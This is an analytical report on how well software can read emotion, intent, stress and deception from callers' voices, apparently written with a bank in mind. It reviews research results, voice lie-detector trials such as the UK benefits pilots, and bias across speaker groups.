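The largest recent test on unscripted speech was a contest using podcast clips at Interspeech 2025, a speech technology conference. The organizers' paper, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025), reports that 93 research teams took part. *MATER* (2025), a paper on one of the entries, reports that the teams had 84,260 training clips from 2,112 speakers and that the final test used 3,200 clips. Each test clip had one of eight labels: angry, contemptuous,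 disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad or surprised.

Random guessing on that test would give a macro-F1 of about 0.13. The entry described in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features* (Ferreira, Gris and colleagues, 2025) scored 0.398, and the leading teams scored slightly above 0.4. The organisers' baseline had scored 0.33 on another test set from the same podcasts. So the best systems get roughly four clips in ten right when choosing among eight emotions.

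Recognising emotion on a phone line would be easier than this contest in one respect, since few companies need to detect contempt, but harder in others. The organisers included equal numbers of each emotion, whereas callers are mostly neutral. According to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), they also gave each clip to at least five annotators and left out of the test any clip on which the annotators couldn't agree, which a bank can't do with callers who are hard to judge.

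In another entry, *Lessons Learnt*, Tzeng, Su and colleagues (2025) changed how their model dealt with rare emotions during training. Its accuracy on an unbalanced test set rose from 0.487 to 0.592, while its macro-F1 stayed at 0.338. They credit the change with better recognition of rare emotions, but that should also have raised macro-F1.

Software does better at rating a voice's valence and arousal than at naming its emotion. Tzeng and colleagues had the best valence score in the contest, a CCC of 0.695, and the top five entries were within 0.008 of each other. For arousal, the baseline system reached 0.67 on the other test set. These scores mean the software's ratings followed the listeners' fairly closely, though CCC isn't on the same scale as macro-F1.

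### Two Spanish call centres

Few researchers have tried recent methods on real customer calls, partly because the recordings are confidential. Martín-Doñas and colleagues have, and their results are the most useful here for a bank. Their data included about 20,500 labelled clips from customer support and 12,100 from debt collection. Speech was calm in 72% of the support clips and 79% of the debt collection clips, and annoyed or angry in roughly one in seven of each.

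The table gives macro-F1 for a system that always picks the most common label, a system that uses only the transcript, and the best system that uses the audio.

| Task | Commonest label | Words only | Best from sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support: calm, annoyed, nervous or satisfied | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Support: calm or emotional | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Support: low or high arousal | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
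| Debt: calm, annoyed or nervous | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Debt: calm or emotional | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Debt: low or high arousal | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The software beat the baseline on every task, and it was much better at detecting emotion in a clip than at identifying which emotion it was. In the support calls it missed many of the nervous and satisfied speakers because its training data had few examples of either. In the debt calls it often confused similar categories, such as excited and slightly excited.

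The labels are less reliable than these scores suggest. The two annotators of the support calls chose the same label 82% of the time, but most clips were calm, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16, compared with 0.67 for the debt calls. Most disagreements on the support calls were over whether a clip was neutral or emotional, and the team counted those clips as emotional. An "emotional" support clip may therefore be one in which only one annotator heard emotion.

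The 0.82 for support calls is also odd. It corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6 between the software and the final labels, much higher than the agreement between the annotators themselves. This is possibly because one annotator called clips emotional far more readily than the other. The team's rule would then have made that person's judgement the correct label, and the software would have learned it. If so, a different annotator could have produced a different system with an equally good score.

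Martín-Doñas and colleagues also tried the system on 15 new debt calls. One person listened to the calls and noted how the emotions developed, while another described the same thing using only the software's output. Their general descriptions matched for all 15 calls, ten of them emotional and five neutral. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a rough outline of a call, but the test was small and general descriptions can easily match. The team warns against using the system for a different language, phone channel or line of business, where they expect it to perform worse and even produce nonsense.

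### How much the sound adds

In the Spanish calls, the best sound-based systems scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher than those using the words. The team tested words and sound separately, so it is unknown how much a company that already has transcripts would gain by analysing voices as well. The large neural networks behind the best results can also pick up some of the words from the audio, so the difference may not be entirely due to tone of voice. With the extended GeMAPS list of hand-picked voice measurements, the score for the four support labels was 0.44, below the 0.52 for words.

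Other results show less benefit from analysing the sound of the voice. In *Emotion Recognition on Call Center Voice Data*, Yurtay, Demirci and colleagues (2024) tested a system on 100,000 sentences from customer calls to Turkcell, a Turkish mobile operator. Turkcell's call-centre experts had labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral. The text model alone reached the headline accuracy of 91%, and adding the voice with a weight of 25% raised it to 91.2%. That gain is doubtful, because giving the voice a weight of only 10% lowered accuracy to 85%, and it's hard to see why a smaller weight would reduce accuracy when a larger one didn't. Two of the four researchers worked for the Turkcell company that supplied the calls.

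In *Text vs. Speech Analysis* (2023), a text model correctly identified customers' sentiment in about 84% of mock calls, and a speech model did so in about 53%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the speech model, which was trained on a public dataset rather than on calls. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) also found that models using only words could match acoustic models and sometimes beat them. But Naini and colleagues concluded from the podcast contest that combining words and sound works well. Tone can convey something that words don't, as when someone says "fine" coldly.

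Words have an advantage partly because of how researchers make the labels. Annotators normally hear what a caller says as well as how she says it. If she says "this is outrageous", they will probably mark her as angry, and software can match that label from the transcript alone.

The balance between words and sound also depends on what the software is meant to measure. Tzeng and colleagues note that researchers widely accept that valence depends more on the words and arousal more on the sound. A transcript may be enough to show that customers dislike a new fee. The voice matters most for someone like the bank caller, whose words are firm but not rude and whose agitation is nearly all in how they speak.

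### Audio models that answer questions

End-to-end audio models should in principle be good at such cases because they process words and voice together, but in tests so far they have relied mostly on the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models on speech in which the words and tone agreed, conflicted, or conveyed an emotion only through the tone. When the words were neutral, the models tended to answer "neutral" whatever the tone. When words and tone conflicted, they failed to tell the emotions apart. Matching the tone to the words improved the results only a little.

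In *Audio System One Model*, Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem on podcasts. They asked six audio models, none of which they had trained for the task, to choose an emotion for each of 3,113 clips labelled with the Interspeech contest's eight emotions. The models' macro-F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.31. DeepSER, a specialised classifier that was part of the contest's winning system, scored 0.40 on the same clips.

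The best of the six, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored 0.311 with the audio and 0.261 with only the transcript, which is 84% of the score with audio. Bellver-Soler and colleagues also tested models on 17 other datasets in which the words give no clue to the emotion, mostly because actors had read the same fixed sentences. The best untrained audio model averaged 0.28 on these datasets. Bellver-Soler and colleagues' own small model, which they built for the purpose and trained on listeners' votes, averaged 0.42.

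The audio models' confidence was no more reliable than their choices. Bellver-Soler and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with the listeners' votes. All six models did worse than a baseline that gives every clip the same probabilities, based on how common each emotion is overall. If one of these models gave an 82% probability that the bank caller was angry, the bank shouldn't take that number at face value.

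Training on the right data helps a good deal. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni improved from 0.256 to 0.357 after training on 169,000 podcast clips. All six models are open and have fewer than nine billion parameters, so much larger commercial models may well do better. A company considering such a model should test it on its own calls, ideally including some where callers say polite words in an impolite tone.

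### Callers' own ratings

Some call centres ask customers how satisfied they were, which gives a rare chance to check predictions against callers' own answers. Companies often want to know about satisfaction, but it isn't an emotion, since a caller can be calm and dissatisfied.

*The role of linguistic and prosodic cues* (Luque, Segura and colleagues, 2017) used 16,908 calls to a telecoms company in Latin America. The company had phoned each customer back and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The team tried to separate dissatisfied customers, who answered 1 or 2, from satisfied ones, who answered 4 or 5. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen satisfied call above a randomly chosen dissatisfied one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

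The voice and turn-taking together scored 0.61. The words alone scored 0.76, and adding pitch and loudness raised that to 0.77. Much of the 0.61 came from features like how often the speakers took turns, which were more useful than measurements of the sound itself. Luque and colleagues' speech recogniser got about 39% of the words wrong on test calls, which is poor by current standards. With today's transcripts, the words would probably score higher and the voice would add even less.

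*Classification of Emotions and Evaluation of Customer Satisfaction from Speech* (Parra-Gallego and Orozco-Arroyave, 2021) reports a better result from sound alone. The researchers used 2,364 voicemails that customers of a Colombian call centre had left after a call, saying what they thought of the service. Their system reached an average recall of 74% in telling satisfied from dissatisfied customers, against 50% for guessing. But the company's quality experts, not the customers, labelled the messages, and the researchers left out those labelled neutral, which made the task easier. Dissatisfied customers also talked for 34 seconds on average and satisfied ones for 16, so the length of a message alone could have given a fair guess.

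People don't do very well at this either. In *Speech sentiment and customer satisfaction estimation in socialbot conversations*, annotators estimated how satisfied users were after chatting aloud with a social bot. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.22 with the users' own ratings, and a model using sound and words did slightly better. These were casual chats with a machine, and a complaint to a bank may be easier to judge. Still, neither software nor listeners seem able to replace asking the customer. Surveys are imperfect too, because angry customers may be the least willing to answer them.

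### False alarms when anger is rare

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 calls and 5% of the callers are angry by the bank's own standard. Like the second program in the earlier example, its detector catches 80% of the angry calls and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These figures are invented and fairly generous.

There are 500 angry calls, and the detector flags 400 of them. There are 9,500 other calls, and it flags 950 of those. So it raises 1,350 flags, of which 400 are right:

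400 / (400 + 950) ≈ 30%

Seven in ten flagged callers aren't angry. This is because angry callers are rare, not because the detector is flawed. Callers who aren't angry outnumber angry ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. The bank could also describe the detector as 89.5% accurate, but a detector that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate.

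The same detector's flags are right more often on a line where more callers are angry. If 20% of the 10,000 callers were angry, as might happen in debt collection, it would raise 1,600 correct flags and 800 false ones, so two flags in three would be right. Even honest vendor figures from one line can therefore be a poor guide to how the detector will perform on another. A buyer needs to know what share of its own calls are angry, which means having people listen to a random sample.

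Software that scores short clips can also flag many calm calls even if it rarely misjudges a clip. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of calm clips, and a calm customer's side of a call makes 40 clips, or about five minutes of talk at the clip length used for the Spanish support calls. If the errors are independent and the bank flags a call whenever any clip triggers the detector, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. The real figure would probably be lower, because errors in one call tend to come from the same voice or the same bad line. Requiring several angry clips in a row would also reduce it, but the software would miss callers who snap once and then apologise.

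### Where it works best

A flag that is wrong 70% of the time can still be a good reason to listen to a recording, though it is a bad reason to hold up a refund. In the first example, a supervisor who listened to all 1,350 flagged calls would find 400 of the 500 angry ones, compared with about 68 if she picked 1,350 calls at random. The false alarms take up her time but do the callers little harm, as long as she listens before anyone acts on the flag.

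The evidence is strongest for telling calm speech from worked-up speech. The Spanish systems did this fairly well, and studies of acted voices also suggest it can be done. Strong anger should be easier to detect than mild irritation, since it tends to be loud as well as negative. The person who judged the 15 debt calls from the software's output found its arousal and valence scales useful for locating the most heated parts. But the arousal score was 0.80 for debt collection and only 0.67 for customer support, where the software had fewer examples of excited speech to learn from. False alarms are also a bigger problem on customer support calls.

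Tracking averages over many calls is another reasonable use. With the detector from the example, the share of calls flagged is 10% plus 0.7 times the share that are angry. If 5% of calls are angry, the detector flags 13.5%. If a billing mistake raised the angry share to 8%, the detector would flag 15.6%. Over 10,000 calls, chance would rarely move the flagged share by more than about 0.7 percentage points, so the bank would notice the rise even though most of the flags were still wrong.

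This only works if the detector's error rates stay the same. A new phone system could make everyone sound harsher, and an advertising campaign could bring in customers whose accents the software handles badly. Either could raise the average even if no more callers were angry than before, and including more calls would not correct the error.

Comparing call workers by the share of their calls flagged as angry also requires many calls. With 50 calls per worker, chance alone can move that share by nearly 10 percentage points in either direction, so the worker ranked as having the "angriest" customers may have done nothing different from their colleagues.

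## Inferring intention, stress and deception

A bank can ask people to listen to a caller and judge how she sounds, but listeners are less help in judging what she intends. The EU AI Act mentions "intent" alongside emotion, and vendors use the word for three different things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

### Three meanings of intent

"Intent" often means the reason for the call. For example, a woman who rings her bank to have a £312 charge removed says so almost at once. A transcript is normally enough to sort calls by reason, because the task depends mostly on callers' words. The bank can check that it has understood her by asking.

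"Intent" can also mean a prediction that the caller will close her account, buy insurance or miss a repayment. A bank can check such a prediction without knowing her state of mind, by storing it and looking at her account three months later. To be worth paying for, the prediction has to be more accurate than a guess based on her account history. Acting on the prediction can also distort the check, because a caller who was about to leave may stay if the bank makes her a better offer. The bank would have to make no offer to a random share of the flagged callers and count how many left.

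Vendors' claims about later behaviour rarely come with that much detail. In the press release *Turning talk into actionable data* (iOCO, 2026), a South African reseller of voice analysis software describes using it to screen job applicants for contact centres. It reports that after six months, the group hired this way had 50% less absenteeism and 40% better retention than a group hired normally. Anyone with the staff records could check those outcomes, but iOCO doesn't give the groups' sizes or explain how it chose them.

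Finally, "intent" can mean a concealed aim, such as getting a refund for a payment the caller made herself. Her later behaviour may not reveal it, because an honest customer and a successful fraudster both accept the refund. The bank needs other evidence, perhaps the shop's delivery records. Vendors have offered to detect concealed aims from the voice since the early 1970s.

### The supposed tremor

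The theory behind voice stress analysis is that lying causes stress, stress changes the voice in a way people can't hear, and a machine can detect the change. The classic version is based on a "microtremor". Muscles in the arm tremble slightly, about ten times a second, when they hold a steady tension. Vendors say the muscles of the larynx do the same, leaving a trace in the voice that disappears under stress.

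The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), sold to American police forces, is based on this theory. *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA* (Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues, 2008) describes how an operator uses it. The program draws a chart of a very short utterance, such as "no". If the outline is roughly triangular, the operator concludes that the speaker is relaxed. A squarer outline, known as "blocking", supposedly indicates stress and possibly a lie.

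Lying often causes stress, but some people lie calmly, and a fraudster who has already told the same story to four banks may be one of them. Stress also affects the voice, and *Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening* cites earlier findings that pitch rises with stress or arousal. But those findings concern pitch, which people can hear and ordinary software can measure, while the CVSA's makers claim to detect something else.

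There is almost no evidence that muscle tremor can be used to detect lies. Vendors cite papers by Olof Lippold's research group in London as the source of the theory. Lippold studied muscles that move the body, mainly in the arms, legs and fingers. In *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, Eriksson and Lacerda (2007) reviewed three decades of the group's papers and found nothing to suggest using the tremor to detect lies.

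They found only one experiment that looked for the tremor in the larynx, where it must occur for the theory to hold. In 1981 Thomas Shipp and Krzysztof Izdebski put wire electrodes into two of a young man's larynx muscles while he held a vowel, and found no regular rhythm between 1 and 20 cycles a second. The same equipment picked up a clear tremor of 9 cycles a second in his biceps. The experiment tested only one man, and the larynx might tremble at a higher rate, but vendors were selling machines that relied on a tremor nobody had found there.

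The tremor is also slow relative to speech. At ten cycles per second, each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, longer than most individual speech sounds, so a short "no" has room for only a few cycles. It is also unclear whether the machines measure a tremor at all. In a US government-funded evaluation, *Investigation and Evaluation of Voice Stress Analysis Technology* (2002), Haddad, Walter and colleagues tested a similar product on artificial voices with tremors of different speeds. The product's stress readings hardly changed, according to Eriksson and Lacerda's account.

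Even a perfect stress meter would not show the bank whether a caller is lying, because lying is only one cause of stress. The caller who has just lost most of her rent money is under stress whether or not she is telling the truth. Eriksson and Lacerda say that no existing method can reliably separate the stress of lying from other kinds.

### Layered Voice Analysis

Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), made by the Israeli company Nemesysco, doesn't rely on the microtremor. Nemesysco has claimed that LVA detects traces of brain activity in the voice and sorts them into states such as stress, excitement and deception. Its training materials mention 8,000 mathematical algorithms applied to 129 voice frequencies. Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues, who specialise in the acoustics of speech, couldn't tell from these descriptions what the program measures (*Stress and Deception in Speech*, 2009).

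Eriksson and Lacerda examined the patent, which includes about 500 lines of the program's code. A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. The program counts "thorns", which are numbers higher or lower than both of their neighbours, and "plateaus", which are runs of nearly equal numbers. It compares the counts in the statements under test with those in a sample of the speaker's ordinary talk, and turns the differences into verdicts. For example, it reports more thorns than usual as more "emotional stress".

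These counts depend heavily on the recording equipment. Suppose six successive numbers are 20, 26, 14, 14, 15 and 22. The 26 is a thorn, and 14, 14, 15 is a plateau. If a machine kept only every second number, the same sound would become 20, 14, 15. The 14 would then be a thorn and the plateau would be gone, so the caller's measured "stress" might change even though her voice had not.

The verdicts look arbitrary. In the patent, a lie score between 60 and 130 indicates truthfulness, one between 50 and 60 sarcasm or humour, and one above 170 untruthfulness. Eriksson and Lacerda found no reason given for any of these limits, or for linking thorns to emotional stress rather than some other state. They rebuilt the calculation and ran it on an interview with a Swedish politician, who was rated untruthful and under low stress. When they swapped the labels, he was rated truthful and under high stress.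 This sounded just as plausible, and they compared the results to a horoscope.

Eriksson and Lacerda analysed the patent, and Nemesysco could reply that its product has improved since. They answer that the company kept citing the patent and that its technical correspondence with researchers matched the patent's code. Nemesysco's founder complained about the article, and the publisher removed it from the journal's website, but the removal doesn't settle who was right. Researchers can avoid the argument over the code by testing the product on people whose honesty they can check.

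### Tests against known truth

Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, checked the tools against urine tests. In early 2006 they asked 319 newly arrested people at the Oklahoma County Jail whether they had recently used marijuana, cocaine, opiates, PCP or methamphetamine. They recorded the answers for analysis by CVSA or LVA, then took urine samples, which gave chemical evidence of who had lied.

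On average across the five drugs, the programs detected 15% of the lies and correctly classified 92% of the truthful answers. LVA detected 21% of the lies on average and the CVSA detected 8%, but very few people lied about opiates or PCP, so these averages are unreliable. The pooled counts are more informative because Damphousse and colleagues also asked the vendors' own experts to interpret the output.

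| Program and reader | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CVSA, research team | 16 of 81 (20%) | 78 of 763 (10%) |
| CVSA, expert | 7 of 36 (19%) | 102 of 379 (27%) |
| LVA, research team | 10 of 67 (15%) | 32 of 667 (5%) |
| LVA, experts | 3 of 68 (4%) | 45 of 668 (7%) |

The researchers, who had a week's training on each program, flagged lies more often than truthful answers. The experts flagged truthful answers more often with both programs, which is a reason to doubt that the researchers' result shows skill. The researchers had also done the interviews, so they may have been influenced by something they noticed in the room. Damphousse and colleagues conclude that neither program beat chance. When the researchers used LVA, it was right on 87% of the answers, less than the 91% it would have scored by marking every answer truthful.

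After seeing the results, LVA's American distributor objected that the questions came too fast, that full-sentence answers made people sound unnatural, and that the speakers had nothing at stake. The first two complaints are weak, since LVA's trainer had insisted on full sentences and approved the plan in writing beforehand, adding "It should work!" The third is more serious, because if arrestees faced no consequences for lying, there may have been little stress to detect.

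Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues made sure that their speakers were stressed. They recruited people with strong views on subjects such as gun control or religion and had them read out statements that contradicted those views. The speakers believed that their peers would see and hear them, and in some conditions they also faced electric shocks set to the highest level they could tolerate. The team combined pulse, sweating and self-reported anxiety into a stress score and kept only the 48 speakers whose score at least doubled. The average increase was 141%. The team extracted a neutral sentence from each recording so that the words would not reveal whether the speaker was lying, and did not let anyone who operated the programs know which clips were lies.

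On these recordings, LVA detected 42% to 56% of the lies or stress it was tested on and raised false alarms on 40% to 65% of the rest. The CVSA had a higher hit rate, 52% to 65%, but also a higher false-alarm rate, 52% to 70%. The vendors' own operators did about as badly as the university's.

A hit rate of 65% sounds respectable until one compares it with the false alarms. Researchers combine the two in a score called *d*′:

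*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. When the CVSA's own experts compared high-stress lies with calm truths, they flagged 65% of the lies and 70% of the truths. Their score was therefore 0.385 − 0.524, or about −0.14, while a coin toss would score 0. Hollien and colleagues set 1 as the minimum for even slight sensitivity, which would take about 69% hits and 31% false alarms. The highest score for either program in any comparison was about 0.3.

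Harnsberger and colleagues answer the objection from the devices' defenders that laboratory lies aren't real lies by noting that LVA flagged about half of the calm and truthful clips. If the recordings contained no real stress, they argue, it should have flagged none. This addresses the false alarms but doesn't prove that LVA would miss a frightened criminal, although the jail study, where people chose their own lies, gives little reason to expect it to catch one. The two laboratory papers used the same speakers, so they count as one experiment on two machines.

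A caller's words may be more informative than her voice. Morgan et al. (2015) report that analysing what people say in a special kind of interview has detected deception at rates of 82% or more, compared with 65% for the polygraph and 50% for guessing. They work on this method themselves, and it requires a proper interview. But a bank that doubts a refund request could at least ask the caller more questions and check her answers.

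### The UK benefits trial

The largest public trial of the technology on telephone calls began in May 2007, when the London borough of Harrow tried it on people claiming help with rent and council tax. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid for the pilots, which used Nemesysco's technology under the name "voice risk analysis".

*Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) describes a typical call. The call worker first asked for harmless facts, such as the claimant's name and address, so that the software could set a baseline for the claimant's normal voice. The worker then asked scripted questions about income, savings and who lived in the home, and heard a beep if the software detected a risk. The worker also listened for suspicious pauses, nervous laughter or aggression, and decided at the end whether to fast-track the claim or investigate it.

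TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers* reported that the process had classified 119 claimants, about 12% of those assessed, as high risk. Investigators found that 43 of them, roughly a third, were receiving the wrong amount. Harrow was delighted with the results and put its savings at £336,711. The process may be better than picking claimants at random, but Harrow would have had to investigate a random sample of the other 88% to find out. The figures also do not separate the software's contribution from that of a careful telephone interview.

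The call workers told Adams and colleagues that the phone conversation helped most, followed by the script and then listening for suspicious behaviour, and that the beeps helped least. Coughs, wind, televisions and the call worker's own voice could all trigger a beep. Some call workers found that a beep made them listen more closely, while others were distracted by wondering what had caused it.

Adams and colleagues couldn't interview enough people the process had wrongly classified as high risk, so the claimants they describe as fairly contented were all people the process had cleared.

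The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent £2.16 million on the trials, or about £48 for each of the 45,000 calls in its evaluation. According to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*, only 5 of 23 pilots were judged a success. Of the nine councils that used the software on new claims, three said it picked out risky callers without too many false alarms. Of the 12 that used it to review existing claims, one called the trial a success. A spokeswoman said the technology wasn't good value for money. The official reason for dropping it, given in the DWP's *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011), was that the department "could not conclude that VRA worked effectively and consistently" for benefits.

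If the outcome depended mostly on the local staff, their scripts and some luck, we would expect a few of the 23 pilots to succeed. It is also possible that the tool works in certain conditions, but the DWP didn't find out which ones.

### Whether belief in the device deters lying

The best argument for these devices is that people who believe in them may be more honest, even if the devices don't work. Psychologists use the term "bogus pipeline" for a machine that people wrongly believe can read their thoughts. In the Oklahoma jail, 30 of the 215 people who tested positive (14%) denied using any drug, compared with 49 of 122 (40%) in an earlier study that used the same procedure without voice analysis.

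This large difference could explain why police officers trust the machines so much. A suspect who thinks his lie has been detected may confess, and the officer then credits the device. But Damphousse and colleagues compared two groups of arrestees about two years apart, rather than randomly assigning people to be told about a lie detector, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The difference also varied a lot by drug. The share of marijuana users who lied about their use fell from 33% in the earlier study to 11% in the later one, while the share for cocaine fell only from 52% to 46%.

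If the effect is real, an empty box with a flashing light would produce it too, and nobody should use that light to decide whose refund to delay. The benefit would fade as people learned that the box was empty, and honest callers would be nervous for no reason. Some potential claimants told Adams and colleagues that they would expect to be anxious on such a call and to set off the alarm.

Deterrence also requires callers to know about the device. In the UK trial, call workers read out a notice at the start, yet most of the claimants interviewed hadn't realised that the software was in use. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Detecting deception* points out that companies can use voice analysis covertly over the phone. Covert use might suit a fraud team, but it can't deter callers from lying. To test whether the notice deters lying, a company could switch the software off,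 read the notice to a random half of its callers, and compare how many lies it later uncovers in each half.

### Selling "risk" in 2025 and 2026

Vendors still sell voice analysis to call centres and insurers but now avoid calling it lie detection, partly for scientific reasons and partly because US law restricts employers' use of lie detectors. iOCO, for example, sells a version of LVA named AuthentIQ, which shows call-centre workers a live display of the customer's emotions. The display is supposed to help them calm customers down or choose when to close a deal. In one press release, iOCO says the product isn't a lie detector, but also that it identifies dishonest job applicants and highlights possible deception among cash-in-transit staff.

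iOCO also reports that about a quarter of the insurance claims it tests show potential fraud or dishonesty. This is the rate at which the software raises suspicion, and it says nothing about how many claims were false. If 5% of the claims were fraudulent and the software caught every one, four out of five suspects would still be honest.

Clearspeed, based in San Diego, goes further in changing the vocabulary. The company's *How Clearspeed differs from the polygraph* (Ng-See-Quan, 2025) says that its product doesn't measure truthfulness, detect deception or understand intent. Callers answer three to five automated yes-or-no questions, and the software rates the "risk" in their voices. *Acorn Group Leverages Clearspeed Voice Technology to Settle Insurance Claims Faster* (Lemoine, 2025) announced that a British insurer was using these scores on claims for theft, fire and accidental damage, to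 speed up the low-risk claims and concentrate on the rest. Clearspeed says most of the ten largest UK insurers are customers. In *Protect program integrity and public confidence*, the company offers much the same service to benefit agencies, the setting in which the DWP gave up on LVA.

A high "risk" score presumably means a higher chance that the answer is false or the claim is fraudulent, since an insurer would otherwise have no reason to investigate the people who score high. If so, the score has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, like any lie detector.

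Clearspeed's evidence consists mainly of business results. Lemoine reports that genuine customers of the British insurer get their money 26% faster. Fox Business' *Marine veteran turns Iraq War lessons into fraud-fighting tech* reports that the insurer Allianz identified more than £92.6 million in fraudulent claims in the first half of 2025, and that its executives described Clearspeed's technology as central to their strategy. These results may well be real, but neither figure shows how many honest people the software flagged or how many fraudsters it cleared. An insurer can pay faster by asking most customers fewer questions, however it chooses them, and it will find more fraud among the people it investigates than among those it doesn't.

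Clearspeed, a trading name of AC Global Risk according to the business directory Inknowvation, has made bolder claims before. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company's chief executive had claimed to determine a person's risk level with over 97% accuracy, and that several audio experts who reviewed its public materials called its claims "bogus" or worse. The experts could review only those materials because the company didn't answer questions about how the technology works.

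The controlled tests in Oklahoma and Florida are nearly twenty years old and cover other companies' products, so they can't show that Clearspeed's scores are worthless. Software trained on thousands of confirmed frauds might detect signs of fraud that counting thorns did not. But Clearspeed doesn't appear to have published error rates from an independent test, and an insurer could measure them without knowing how the software works. It would score every claim, hide the scores from its investigators, and have them fully investigate a few hundred claims chosen at random. If fraud was no more common among the high-scoring claims than the low-scoring ones, the insurer could do without the software.

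## Who is misread more often

A buyer can't tell from an overall error rate whether the software misreads all callers equally often or mostly misreads people with a particular accent, illness or way of speaking. People use "bias" for four different problems here, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

The simplest form of bias is unequal error rates, where the software misjudges some groups more often than others. Reference labels can also be prejudiced, for example when annotators tend to hear Black speakers as angry. This is harder to spot because researchers test the software against the same labels. Training data can also leave groups out. For example, it may not include recordings of people with Parkinson's disease speaking calmly. The same score can also have unequal consequences. Even if the software is equally accurate for two callers, a two-week delay to a £312 refund may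 be a nuisance for one with savings but leave the other unable to pay her rent.

Suppose a bank takes calls from 1,000 people with accent A and 1,000 with accent B, and in each group 950 are calm and 50 are angry. Its anger detector wrongly flags 8% of the calm callers with accent A (76 people) and 16% of those with accent B (152 people). It also correctly flags 40 of the angry callers in each group. Of the callers it flags, 34% of those with accent A are angry, compared with 21% of those with accent B.

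The bank could easily miss this. Its detector is 91% accurate for accent A and 84% accurate for accent B, a difference that sounds modest. If only one caller in ten had accent B, the false-alarm rate for all calm callers would be 8.8%, barely above the rate for accent A alone. To find the problem, the bank has to count errors separately for each accent, which requires knowing each caller's accent. Researchers often lack such information too, and *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, treats better records about speakers as a precondition for most other progress.

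### Men and women

Researchers have studied gender more than any other difference between speakers. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 models on six datasets, four of acted speech and two of podcasts. Overall scores were slightly higher for women, but the gaps for some emotions were large. On Mandarin podcasts, the F1 score for happiness was about 29 points higher for women, while the score for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men. On English podcasts, the largest gap in women's favour was for anger, at roughly 8 to 10 points.

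The gaps mostly followed the training data. When the women in a dataset expressed an emotion more often than the men, the software tended to score better on that emotion for women. The correlation ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 for acted speech and from 0.22 to 0.62 for podcasts. The scoring method may explain some of this, because F1 tends to be higher for common emotions even if the software treats identical clips identically.

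A gender gap measured on one dataset may not hold on another. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) examined models transferred between datasets. With one method, the anger score was about 70% for men and 60% for women in one setting, but 48% for men and 64% for women in another.

*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested five audio models on television dialogue in English, Japanese and German. Given only the sound, four of the models had recall gaps between men and women of 9 to 10 percentage points, averaged over the emotions. The fifth, Ultravox, had a gap of under 3 points, but it also had the lowest overall score, so its small gap mainly reflects poor performance for both men and women. Adding a transcript narrowed the overall gender gap for three models and widened it for two. Television dialogue comes from a limited cast, so some of these gaps may reflect individual actors.

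Whether the software misreads women or men more often depends on the emotion, the language and the training data, so a bank would have to measure this on its own calls.

### Accent, language and race

Few studies have directly tested emotion recognition by accent, but one that did is fairly reassuring. *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (Derington, Wierstorf et al., 2023) compared predictions by accent, language, pitch and gender. According to a summary in *Affect Models Have Weak Generalizability to Atypical Speech* (Narain, Romana et al., 2025), results varied between models, but most predicted about the same mix of emotions for each group as for speakers overall. This doesn't prove equal accuracy, because a detector could flag 10% of callers with each of two accents and be right about most of the flags for one accent but few for the other.

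The effect of language is clearer. Kimi-Audio, one of the models Pang and colleagues tested, had an F1 score of 58% in English and 24% in Japanese from sound alone. *A Case Study on the Independence of Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) found that fear and disgust sounded different in Bangla and English, and that non-native speakers tended to express emotions in English as they did in their native language. The study was small, but if it is right, a bank can't solve the problem by checking that its software works in English.

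Most of the evidence on race is indirect. In a 2020 audit by Koenecke and colleagues, five commercial speech recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers (cited in Shamsaie and Modarressi, *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, 2026). The audit tested transcription rather than emotion recognition, but it matters for call analytics because a system that scores transcribed words will score more incorrect words for Black callers.

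Even a perfect transcript can lead to biased scores. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested text models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half with many features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Three African American annotators fluent in the dialect provided the reference labels for those tweets. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in General American English and 60% of tweets in the African American dialect. Profanity influenced both the models and the annotators from outside the community more than it influenced the three fluent speakers.

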